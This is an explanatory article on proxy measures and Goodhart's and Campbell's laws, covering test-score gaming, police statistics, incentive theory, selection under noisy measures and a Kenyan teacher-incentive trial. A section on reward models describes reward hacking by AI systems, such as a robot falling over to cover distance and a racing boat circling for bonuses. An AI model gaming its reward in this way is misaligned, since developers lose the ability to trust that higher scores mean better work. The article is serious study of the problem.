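# Gaming and Redefinition of Proxy Measures in Education, Performance Funding and Reward Models

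## Proxies, gaming and redefinition

A proxy is a measure that stands in for something harder to measure. Schools, universities, police forces and machine-learning systems are often judged by proxies. Test scores stand in for learning, the number of graduates for a useful education, and the share of crimes solved for good policing. A proxy is informative as long as it moves with the thing it stands for. But when someone's income, rank or survival depends on it, the people responsible for it look for ways to raise it that have little to do with its purpose. The people who set the proxy may then revise it, either to stop this or because an easier target suits everybody.

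In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Donald Campbell (1979), an American psychologist who worked on methods for judging social programmes, thought that achievement tests could be good indicators of what pupils know, provided teachers taught normally and aimed at general competence. When the scores become the aim of the teaching, he argued, the tests lose their value as indicators and the teaching suffers. His example was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how far each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to particular items on the final test.

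The Texarkana case has all the parts of the problem. The *goal*, meaning what the body that set the measure wanted, was for the children to learn. The *proxy* was the gain in test score. Because pay depended on it, the proxy was also a *target*, which is a proxy with money, sanctions, rank or (for a machine-learning system) training updates attached. The authorities that paid for the lessons were the *principal*, the economists' term for whoever sets a task, and the contractors were the *agent*, the term for whoever carries it out. An agent can be a person, a college or a computer model. The contractors engaged in *gaming*, which means they raised the proxy by means that did not advance the goal.

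### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Campbell had been working towards this for ten years. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) he warned that governments which steered by social indicators would tend to make the indicators "the goal of social action", in place of the problems behind them. He also expected politically motivated changes in record keeping once the figures were put to public use. *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (1991), which he wrote in 1971, adds that the validity of indicators is likely to change once decisions depend on them. He left the direction of the change open, since officials might keep a record better because people were watching it, or might keep it more defensively.

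In the 1979 paper he restated this more strongly, as what he called pessimistic laws, "at least for the U.S. scene". The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track. He took his evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

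In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for a monetary aggregate, one of several measures of the total money in the economy. Each country picked the aggregate that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), posted on a central-banking blog, the British economist Charles Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a throwaway line, and says he based it on only limited observation.

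Luck may explain part of what Goodhart saw. Whoever picks the series with the best record so far picks good luck along with real stability, and the luck does not last. Campbell made the same point in 1969 about traffic deaths, which tend to fall after an exceptionally bad year whatever the government does. But if luck were the whole explanation, the chosen aggregate should end up looking like the others. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, reports work from 1985 on a range of developed economies in which the targeted aggregate in each country bore a different relationship to the economy than the untargeted ones did. That fits Goodhart's reading, though governments chose their targets for a reason, so the targeted aggregates may have differed from the others anyway.

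The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the spread of audit in British universities. She was restating Keith Hoskin, who had put Goodhart's remark in similar terms a year earlier. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which tells people less about a particular student the more everyone expects students to get one. The law's meaning has since drifted. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes Strathern's sentence but defines the law as the observation that measuring something changes behaviour, whether or not the measure is a target.

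These claims differ, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. Goodhart's claim is about a regularity that breaks. The count of money could be perfectly accurate and still stop predicting inflation because people behaved differently under the target. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) describes a modern version in which a prediction model learns from clean data, and the people who later face it spend money or effort to change the characteristics it relies on.

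Campbell made two claims, and spoke of laws in the plural. The first is that the indicator becomes corrupt. When police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, officers could leave a complaint out of the books until they had solved the case, which made the published rate wrong. The second is that the work suffers. Campbell's example, from Jerome Skolnick's research on policing, is a burglar caught in the act who gets a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confesses to. Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them. Better record-keeping would correct the clearance rate but would not change the burglar's sentence.

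Strathern's wording covers all of this and is the most absolute. She says a measure "ceases" to be good, whereas Campbell says it becomes more exposed to corruption, which can happen by degrees. Campbell's weaker version is easier to defend. He himself pointed out in 1969 that the United States had managed to produce unemployment and cost-of-living figures that embarrassed the administrations publishing them, and censuses that led some states to lose seats in Congress.

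Jeff Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell came before Goodhart, since versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) allows that Campbell "arguably has scholarly precedence", and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. Campbell's famous sentence comes from a paper with a complicated printing history, and a reference list in *Teacher quality and pre/post tests*, a post on a physics mailing list, dates one printing to 1975, the year of Goodhart's remark. On that sentence alone, the two men would be nearly tied, but the idea is plainly there in 1969, so Rodamar seems to be right. Neither man discovered the phenomenon, though. Campbell cited studies from the 1950s of Soviet factories that made only their heaviest goods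 (the largest nails, say) when planners judged them by weight of output, and only their smallest when planners judged them by number of items.

### How an agent can respond to a target

If part of a school's budget depends on the share of its pupils who pass a test, the school can respond by teaching better. The funder hopes for this response, and it does happen. Anyone who leaves it out of an account of targets will mistake every rise in scores for fraud.

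The school can also shift effort towards what the test counts, moving hours from history to arithmetic, or from topics that seldom come up to topics that always do. Campbell describes an employment office that judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to hurried, useless interviews. Rating staff by the number of people they placed in work led them to concentrate on the easiest cases and neglect the people who most needed help, a practice known as creaming. Shifted effort is not always gaming. Pupils do learn arithmetic from an extra hour of it, and whether the exchange was a good one depends on what they lost elsewhere. The Texarkana contractors are an extreme case, in which the gain hardly extends beyond the items on the test. Campbell reports that people generally thought this scandalous but were still debating whether it was acceptable to drill pupils on similar items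 from other tests. Where people draw the line depends on whether they want competence in the subject or a certificate.

Another method is *reclassification*, which means moving cases into or out of the group that the measure counts. A school can put weak pupils in a category that does not sit the test, or keep them out of the year group that does. Campbell held that President Nixon's crackdown on crime mainly changed the crime figures, because police forces under-recorded offences and downgraded others to less serious classes. Reclassification can be hard to catch because each decision may be defensible by itself, as when a pupil really needs the exemption or a theft really is minor. The pattern shows only when someone compares the totals with earlier ones.

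Last, the agent can manipulate the record. Staff can alter answer sheets, and police can leave complaints unrecorded. Where pay depends on gains, lowering the starting score works as well as raising the final one, and Campbell had heard rumours of programmes that gave the first test in a way designed to keep scores low. The principal cannot tell from the score alone which methods the agent used. The agent's mixture of methods depends on how much effort each takes and how much of it the principal can see, a choice that economists have since modelled formally.

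### Changes to the measure itself

The principal that sets a target also has an interest in the result. Goodhart compared his law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships found in old data mislead because people adjust their behaviour when policy changes. Goodhart thought his own law was somewhat more general because authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it, a point that readers of Strathern's version tend to miss. These authorities may change their own conduct to meet the target, or choose not to intervene when they see somebody manipulating the result.

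*Redefinition* is a change in what the measure counts or in what people take as success. It comes in three kinds, a grouping made for the present text and not a standard one:

- A *repair* closes a loophole, as when Orlando Wilson, reorganising the Chicago police, reformed the recording of crimes so that complaints no longer stayed out of the books.
- A *loosening* makes success easier, as when a state lowers its cut score, the test score at which a student counts as proficient.
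- A *substitution* occurs when people come to treat the measure as the goal, as the Texarkana contractors did when they argued that the agreed goal was defined as higher scores on that one test.

Wilson's reform shows how repairing a measure can make it less comparable over time. Recorded petty larceny in Chicago rose sharply, as he had predicted, while the figures for murder hardly changed. Anyone looking only at the larceny figures would have concluded that the new management had brought a wave of theft. Campbell generally advised reformers to keep an imperfect measure comparable over time and tolerate its faults. He accepted that Wilson could not do this, because resentful patrolmen could have created an apparent crime wave by starting to record the complaints they had been leaving out.

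Loosening a measure breaks the series in the same way as repairing it, and the two can be hard to distinguish from the figures alone. The direction of the jump helps somewhat, since closing a loophole usually makes the agent look worse. But it is not conclusive, because a principal that lowers a cut score often describes the old one as a mistake and is occasionally right.

A substitution leaves no such mark, because the rule doesn't have to change. It can also result from an attempt to fix a measure. According to Campbell, American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties in Vietnam were so inflated that the military introduced a stricter measure, the body count, which included only bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to judge battalions by it, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself, alongside older goals such as holding territory.

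### The audit measure

Better teaching and every kind of gaming can raise a score, so a higher score alone does not show which has occurred. Researchers therefore look for an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same goal with no reward attached. The agent has little reason to game it, so a real gain should appear on both measures, while a gain from gaming should appear mainly on the rewarded one.

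If scores on a state test rise by 12 points over four years, and scores on a no-stakes test in the same subject and on the same scale rise by 4, a third of the gain has carried over to the second test. The other 8 points may be *score inflation*, the part of a rise in test scores that does not reflect a rise in what students know. In the United States, the test usually used for this comparison is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of students and has no consequences for their schools.

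The 8-point gap may not all come from gaming, because the two tests may cover somewhat different material. If the state test includes more geometry and schools have taught more geometry, some of the gap is learning that the audit missed. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, which distorts the comparison if their effort changes from one year to the next. The comparison can also miss reclassification, since a school that gets its weakest pupils exempted from both tests will raise both averages. An audit measure works only while no rewards depend on it. A principal who starts paying for results on it because it is accurate turns it into a target and can no longer rely on it as a check.

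Campbell argued in a 1969 paper that every measure is faulty, so governments should use several measures with independent faults, let the political opposition add its own indicators, and keep the basic records public and audited by both parties. In 1971 he returned to a proposal for data-collection agencies independent of the programmes they monitor. An outside evaluator discovered what the Texarkana contractors were doing.

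### Reward models

AI developers face the school's problem when they want a model to give good answers but have no formula for a good answer. Instead, they ask people to rate the model's outputs or say which of two is better. They use these judgements to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how good any output is as a single score. Developers then use the score either to pick the best of several outputs or to train the first model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters' judgements are a proxy for quality, and raters overlook errors and can be misled by a confident tone. The score is in turn a proxy for those judgements. The reward model is trained on a limited sample of them and may be badly wrong about outputs unlike any in that sample. Once training updates depend on the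 score, it is a target, with the developer as principal and the model in training as agent.

This agent needs no intention to cheat, because training strengthens any behavior that scores well, whatever the reason. When an AI system scores well without doing the intended task, this is called *reward hacking*. TDWI (2026), a trade publication on data and analytics, gives two examples from reinforcement learning. A robot that was supposed to move quickly made itself very tall and fell over, which covered the distance faster than walking, and a simulated racing boat drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Both failures would be obvious to anyone watching. Failures in written answers are often much harder to see, so experimenters use a stronger scorer, called the *gold reward*, as a stand-in for the true goal. They keep it out of the training and use it only to check whether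 a higher score still means a better answer.

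## Theory of why pressure on a proxy separates it from the goal

A proxy that has tracked a goal for years can stop tracking it because people change their behaviour, or because selecting the highest scorers also selects the largest errors in the proxy. Economists have mostly studied the change in behaviour and computer scientists the selection, using rather different mathematics. A school that pays teachers by results and then promotes those with the best results faces both problems.

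### Effort moves to what the measure counts

In the older economic theory of incentives, the agent has a single task, and the main drawback of paying by results is risk. Results depend partly on luck, so a cautious agent wants extra pay to accept an uncertain wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, thought this did not explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. Their model gives the agent several tasks. Their leading example was the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents of the idea feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested.

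In their model the agent chooses a list of efforts, e, one for each task. The efforts cost the agent C(e) and bring the principal a benefit B(e), which the principal may never observe. What the principal does observe is a set of signals, each of which depends on the efforts and on normally distributed noise. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal, and α stands for the list of rates. The agent picks the efforts that bring the most pay net of their cost. Knowing this, the principal sets the rates so as to maximise

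B(e) − C(e) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, Σ describes the noise, and αᵀΣα is the variance that the noise gives to the agent's pay. The fixed sum does not appear, because it only divides the surplus between the two.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then concentrate on the case in which, pay aside, the agent cares only about total effort and not how it is divided among tasks, so higher pay for one task always draws some effort away from the others. An incentive for one task is therefore less desirable when competing tasks are harder to measure. At the extreme, the best contract is a fixed wage, even though a good measure of one task exists and the agent would respond to an incentive based on it.

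Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between teaching the subject (t hours) and coaching pupils for the test (c hours). The score is t + 2c and learning is t + 0.2c. If she spends all ten hours teaching, the score and learning are both 10. Each hour she moves to coaching adds 1 to the score and takes 0.8 from learning, so ten hours of coaching give a score of 20 and learning of 2. A bonus on the score pays twice as much for an hour of coaching as for an hour of teaching, so if she is otherwise indifferent between the two, even a penny a point will lead her to spend all ten hours coaching.

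A fixed wage gives the teacher no reason to coach, and it works better than any bonus tied to the score if she would teach without a bonus. If she would otherwise stay at home or teach for less than two hours, the school gets more learning by paying the bonus, even though the score is a bad measure. Much of the disagreement about paying teachers by results is about how hard they work without a bonus. People who think teachers already work hard worry that bonuses will misdirect their effort, while people who think many do not are willing to accept some misdirection in return for more effort.

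### Correlation is the wrong test

Suppose that before the school offers a bonus, every teacher spends nine-tenths of her time teaching and one-tenth coaching, and teachers differ only in how many hours they work. Each hour then adds 1.1 to the score and 0.92 to learning, so score and learning are perfectly correlated across teachers. From these records, the school would conclude that the score is an ideal measure, because no teacher in them divided her time differently. The bonus would still push teachers to spend more of their time coaching.

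George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) studies contracts in which pay depends on something other than the principal's objective. A measure provides a good incentive if the actions that raise it also advance the goal, and past correlation between the two may not show whether they do. Marks from an oral examination that depend heavily on the examiner's mood may correlate poorly with learning and still be a sound basis for pay, if teachers can raise them only by teaching. The drawback is risk, since teachers' pay would also vary with the examiner's mood.

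Baker also showed that such contracts generally fall short of the best possible result even when the agent doesn't mind risk. A slightly modified version of the teacher's case illustrates the loss. She now chooses how long she works, and each activity becomes more tiring the more she does of it, so the cost of her effort is t²/2 + c²/2 for t hours of teaching and c hours of coaching. A unit of learning is worth 1. A bonus of b per point leads her to teach for b hours and coach for 2b, which produces 1.4b of learning at an effort cost of 2.5b². The surplus, the value of learning minus the cost of effort, is largest when b is 0.28, at about 0.2. If the school could pay for learning itself, the right bonus would be 1 and the surplus 0.52. The school should therefore attach only a small bonus to the distorted measure, and it still loses more than half of the possible gain, although nobody in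 the example dislikes risk.

Besides setting pay, the principal can choose how to group tasks into jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the principal should give easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks to another with weak ones. In a school, this would mean separate teachers for basic skills and for higher-level thinking. The principal can also restrict how agents spend their time, which is most useful where performance is hard to reward.

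They point to existing practice as evidence. Franchisees face steep incentives while managers of identical company-owned shops often receive no incentive pay, and a newspaper may pay a freelance by the word but its own reporter a salary. These patterns fit the model, but they were known before it, and there are other theories of why firms hire people instead of contracting with them. The model also assumes that the agent makes a single decision and that pay rises linearly with the signals. It explains why effort would shift and in which direction, but trials are needed to measure how far it shifts in a real school.

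### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Coaching is only one way a proxy can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways, building on an earlier scheme of Garrabrant's. They start with a regulator who cannot see the goal and so accepts only cases whose proxy exceeds a threshold.

A school that gives a prize for the highest mark in one examination rewards luck as well as knowledge, so the winner will tend to do somewhat worse next time. This is the *regressional* variant, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Any measure that is not exact has this problem.

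The *extremal* variant appears when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship. Among pupils who do up to two hours of homework a night, those who do more may well learn more. A school that selected pupils who did seven hours would find exhausted children. Sometimes the original rule was too simple, as when a straight line fits the ordinary cases but the true relationship is curved. In other cases the relationship changes beyond some point, as with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

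*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It treats the regressional variant as the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount a high score accordingly. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp and does not show in the earlier data.

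The *causal* variant requires someone to intervene. Manheim observes that students who sit near the front of a class typically get better grades, but that a teacher who moved the weakest students to the front would probably destroy the relationship, which exists because keen students choose to sit there. Nobody cheats in this example, and the teacher may be acting in good faith. In another example, from Manheim and Garrabrant, students take two tests whose results correlate partly because both reward test-taking skill. A teacher who trains everyone in that skill removes one source of the correlation, so one test then predicts the other less well.

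Finally, the *adversarial* variant involves a second party with its own aims. High-school grades correlate with success at college, so colleges select on them, and students who know this can take easier courses. The regulator may also create the motive by offering a reward, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a supposed case in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Which variant applies depends on who is acting. A teacher who alters marks that she herself uses to follow her class makes a causal error, but the same act is adversarial if her employer pays her by those marks.

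*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant seems remote from the original law. Both objections have some force. Goodhart's remark concerned regularities that collapse when used for control, whereas in the regressional case the relationship between proxy and goal does not change, and the selected cases just do worse on the goal than their proxy scores suggested. An adversary also has no separate method, since Manheim and Garrabrant describe agents who cause failure through the other three variants. It may be clearer to think of three mechanisms, any of which an interested party can trigger deliberately. Keeping the adversarial category is still useful in practice, because a school can use a formula to correct for luck but not for a student who will read the formula and respond to it.

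### How much selection costs when errors are normal

The regressional case has an exact solution. Suppose each candidate's goal value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with the same distribution. The correlation between proxy and goal is then about 0.71. In this example, a school takes the candidate with the highest proxy value out of 1,000.

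The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so the winner's expected proxy value is about 4.6. Goal and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this on average, and the winner's expected goal value is about 2.3.

The winner's proxy score of 4.6 greatly overstates the expected quality of 2.3. But 2.3 is still far above the average of 0, and a school that could see the goal directly would have got only 3.24. With a million candidates, the expected proxy is about 6.9 and the expected goal about 3.4, so harder selection widens the gap but still improves the goal. To get an unbiased estimate of the original winner's quality, the school can retest the winner on an audit measure whose errors are independent of the proxy's. The second score will average 2.3.

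### Heavy-tailed errors

The result depends on very large errors being very rare, as they are in a normal distribution. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as the goal plus an error. They find that the shape of the error's tail largely determines what happens among the top few per cent by the measure as selection becomes stricter.

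In a simplified version, half of the candidates for a course know the subject and have a goal value of 1, while the other half do not and have a goal value of 0. Each candidate's score is this value plus an error, and the school admits everyone who scores above a cut-off. The share of admitted candidates who know the subject is as follows:

| Distribution of errors | Cut-off 2 | Cut-off 4 | Cut-off 10 |
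|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Exponential, mean 0.5 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Power law (the chance of an error above x is 1/x²·⁵, for x of at least 1) | 85% | 67% | 57% |

Suppose knowing the subject adds one point to a candidate's test score, and the rest of the score is random error. To reach a cut-off of 10, a candidate who knows the subject needs an error of at least 9, and one who doesn't needs an error of at least 10. If errors are normally distributed, the smaller error is thousands of times more likely, so nearly everyone who passes knows the subject. If they are exponentially distributed, each further point on the cut-off removes the same proportion of both groups, so raising it doesn't change the share of passing candidates who know the subject. If they follow a power law, an error of at least 9 is only slightly more likely than one of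 at least 10, so candidates pass mainly because of large errors, and knowing the subject barely improves their chances.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for goals spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the expected value of the goal among those selected rises and then stays level, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back towards the population average, which they call the strong law. Selecting too hard is then harmful in the sense that a school does worse than if it had stopped earlier, and roughly as well as if it had chosen at random.

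They also give a rough rule for how strictly one can safely select in such cases. If proxy and goal correlate at 0.99, one should not select more strictly than the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of about 0.99995. Hardly any measure in education comes close to 0.99. However, these figures assume a bounded goal and heavy-tailed errors. If the goal also has a heavy tail, and that tail is heavier than that of the errors, the measure remains excellent however strictly one selects. If the errors have the heavier tail, strict selection does cause harm, but in one of their calculations only when selecting about one in four million.

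These results assume that errors are independent of the goal. Without that assumption, selecting on the measure can do far more harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, yet stricter selection drives the expected goal down without limit. The error has its thickest tail where the goal is worst, so the most extreme scores come mostly from the worst cases. They also run a small simulation of a content recommender in which the measure underestimates how addicted the user becomes to the content. Measure and goal correlated at 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the system. The version that scored highest on the measure got 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, while another version reached 56,539 on the goal. They do not present the simulation as strong evidence about real systems.

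### When errors depend on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, take up the dependent case in general. If goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal among cases with a measure above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

When the variances are equal and the covariance is zero, this gives m/2, the same even split between merit and luck as in the earlier example. They call the outcome benign when the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure falls to zero among the selected cases.

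They state the result for goals that vary more than the errors do, which guarantees that a + c is positive. If the goal instead has variance 1 and the errors have variance 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with the goal, the multiplier is −0.25. Selecting the highest scorers then selects pupils who know less than average, even without heavy tails. Such a negative covariance might arise if the teachers whose pupils learn least coach them hardest. A school would not adopt a measure that already did this, but it might adopt one whose errors were independent of learning and then create the negative covariance by attaching a reward.

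In their other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, and the error follows a power law and tends to be larger where the goal is small. Selection then drives the expected goal to zero, its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Heavier tails are therefore not always worse, and how errors depend on the goal can matter as much as how large they get.

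Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know the shape of the tail, because they cannot write down the true goal, and so cannot tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. They conclude that there should be a limit on how far developers optimise such systems, and hold that the harmful case is a plausible default. They seem right about what developers cannot know, at least for outputs unlike any that people have already checked. They base the default on their judgement that a complicated goal leaves many directions in which errors can grow. It does not follow from the mathematics, which, as they acknowledge, covers only particular families of distributions.

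### Goals with parts left out

The most common reason for a large error is that the proxy omits part of the goal. Manheim points out that if a school is judged half on reading and half on arithmetic, then science, art and physical education count for nothing. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They assume that the goal increases with each of several attributes, that the proxy counts only some of these, that limited resources force a trade-off between them, and that the agent keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can. Under these assumptions, the agent takes resources away from the omitted attributes until they are as low as they can go.

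A school might have ten hours to divide between arithmetic and art, and want to maximize the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each, so that the first hours in each subject are worth the most. An even split gives a total of 4.5. If the measure counts only arithmetic, all ten hours go there and the total falls to 3.2. The last hour taken from art is worth far more than the hour of arithmetic that replaces it. The loss is limited here because art cannot fall below zero hours, and having no art is not a catastrophe. When an omitted attribute has no such floor, the loss can grow without bound, and the paper gives conditions under which it does.

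The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Omitting an attribute from the proxy may do no harm if the attributes do not compete, as when better reading also helps with history, or if the agent stops early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that a principal who keeps updating the proxy can do better than one who fixes it at the start, which is relevant to measures whose owners revise them as they discover gaming.

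Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call a proxy *unhackable* if no change in behaviour can raise its expected value while lowering the expected value of the goal. In the standard reinforcement learning setting they use, both values are sums weighted by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If the agent may choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, even a carefully designed proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours as the goal does, except in trivial cases where either the proxy or the goal has the same value for every behaviour.

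The teacher's hours show why. Score and learning are both weighted sums of hours of teaching (t) and coaching (c), with weights of 1 and 2 for the score and 1 and 0.2 for learning. Unless the two sets of weights are proportional, doing more of one activity and less of the other can raise one sum while lowering the other. The guarantee holds again if there are few choices. For example, if the timetable allowed only ten, five or no hours of teaching, and no coaching, a higher score would always mean more learning.

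Unhackability is a very strict requirement, though, because a proxy fails it if even one harmful change exists, however small the harm and however unlikely the agent is to find it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that most proxies do much damage in use.

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), Yohan John and colleagues argue more broadly that whenever a system rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, pressure tends to make the proxy a worse approximation to the goal. They find the same mechanism in brains, markets and animal mating displays, and accept that the failure is often only partial. Their claim is harder to apply to natural selection than to a school board, which could state its goal, however vaguely. Natural selection has no goal, so it isn't obvious what a peacock's tail has failed to achieve. The pressure may also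 be weak, or something else may counteract it. When the proxy's errors are normally distributed, the pressure is always present, but selecting on the proxy is still worthwhile.

### Designing a measure that stays useful

A proxy can remain useful as a target if the easiest way to raise it is to do the work it stands for. When people select on it, very large errors should be rarer than very large differences in the goal, and selection should stay within the range where someone has checked the relationship between proxy and goal. Whatever the proxy omits needs another kind of protection, such as a rule, a separate job or a professional habit that the reward does not override. Whoever sets the target can seldom verify all of this beforehand. Manheim recommends at least imagining how people would game a measure before adopting it, and setting dates to review it, since measures that work well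 at first tend to drift from the goal as people adapt. He also describes several ways to make the measure itself harder to game, all of which have drawbacks.

Several measures are usually harder to game together than one, because they call for different behaviour. Suppose the school adds an oral examination whose score rises by 1 for each hour of teaching and not at all with coaching. Teaching becomes the teacher's best choice once the oral counts for more than half of the reward. If it counts for less, she still coaches, so a small weight has no effect. Manheim notes that even a crude measure of a neglected subject, such as the time spent on art, can relieve the pressure to abolish that subject. But adding measures makes the reward more complex. People respond less to a reward when they cannot tell what earns it, and the designer finds it harder to foresee how they will game the combination.

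If a measure is secret, people cannot aim at it, and if they understand the goal they may pursue that instead. But with each round of rewards they can work out some of what is being measured, and managers who are judged on the same results have a motive to leak the details. Secrecy suits measures that the principal uses once and then replaces, as schools do with examination papers, though even there a pupil who knows the usual types of question has an unfair advantage.

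*Later specification.* The principal can wait until the work is finished before setting part of the measure, such as the weights on its components, or can drop any component that somebody has evidently gamed. Unlike a secret formula, the final one can be simple and public. But feedback arrives too late to guide anyone's work, and those who lose will suspect the principal of choosing weights to favor its friends. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to part of the measure and having someone with no direct involvement make it.

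*Randomisation.* Designers can set the weights or the content of a test at random. Suppose some tests, picked at random, use unfamiliar questions on which an hour of coaching adds only 0.2 to the score instead of 2. If this happens more than five times in nine, an hour of coaching adds less than 1 on average, and a teacher who wants the highest expected score will teach. Unlike secrecy, this works even if she knows the odds. Randomly assigning different weights to different groups also shows which weights work. However, random weights fit the goal less closely than well-chosen ones, and people may resent a reward that depends on a draw.

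Two of Manheim's other options reduce the pressure instead of disguising the target. A principal can pay only for reaching an adequate level, which removes the reason to chase extreme scores, or can add human judgement, such as ratings by colleagues. But ratings take time and reward people who curry favour, while thresholds encourage complacency, and a limit can itself become a target. In his example, airlines responded to a cap on crews' working hours by scheduling as close to it as they could, which may have left some crews more tired than before.

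He rates these options on immediacy, simplicity, fairness and resistance to corruption. The ratings are his own assessments, not based on experiments, and he expects the right mixture to vary with the setting. For example, a public examination has to be fair in a way that a company's bonus scheme may not. He also accepts that a principal may do best to stop measuring, and cites research on civil servants by Imran Rasul and colleagues, which found that greater autonomy was associated with better results. For the teacher with ten hours, stopping measurement amounts to paying a fixed wage, and whether that is wise depends on how many of those hours she would teach if nobody counted the score.

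## Randomised trials of incentives tied to measures

When test scores rise after a school starts paying for them, the payment may not be the cause. Schools that choose to offer bonuses may have keener head teachers, or their scores may have been rising already. In a randomised trial, researchers choose by lottery which schools get the reward, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the reward caused the difference. Randomisation doesn't show whether higher scores reflect learning or coaching, so researchers also need to compare both groups on an audit measure.

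The trials report effects in standard deviations, a unit of spread that makes results from different tests roughly comparable. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to the teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from 100 that the education ministry considered most in need of help. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, followed all 100 schools during the two-year programme and for a year afterwards. Teachers had plenty of room to do more, since about a fifth were absent during unannounced visits.

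The charity judged each school by its pupils' average marks in the district exams for grades 4 to 8, with separate prizes for high marks and for improvement. Teachers at the winning schools received goods, from a suit worth about $51 down to bed linen and a blanket worth $26, which came to between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary. Nearly half of the schools won a prize. To stop schools from pushing out weak pupils, the formula counted everyone enrolled at the start. A pupil who missed the exam got zero in English and 15 marks out of 100 in most other subjects, where guessing would have earned about 25.

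By the second year, the programme schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead of the comparison schools on the formula. About 0.14 of this came from getting more pupils to sit the exam, for which families paid about $2, and another 0.08 came from better marks among those who sat it. The share of pupils who sat the exam was 7 percentage points higher than in the comparison schools. For each extra candidate, a real result averaging 38 marks across subjects replaced a penalty score averaging about 13. That difference is about 2.06 standard deviations, and 7 per cent of it is 0.14.

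The charity had designed the penalty to keep pupils in school, but the drop-out rate did not change. The main effect was that more of the pupils already enrolled took the district exams. This does not mean they learned more, though some may have benefited from the practice for the leaving exam, which determines who goes on to which secondary school.

The audit measure was a free exam set by the charity, with no prizes attached. In the second year, most of its questions required written answers, while almost all questions on the government exam were multiple choice. After adjusting for earlier scores, Glewwe and colleagues estimated the programme's effect as 0.14 on the government exam and −0.02 on the charity's. Neither estimate is precise, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

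Other evidence from the same schools makes coaching the more likely explanation. On the charity's English test, the programme raised performance more on the harder multiple-choice questions than on the fill-in-the-blank questions, and teachers at preparation sessions told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question unanswered. Headmasters in programme schools were 7 percentage points more likely to report holding such sessions. Teachers came to school no more often than before. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they were setting more homework because of the programme, but pupils' reports of homework did not differ between the two groups of schools.

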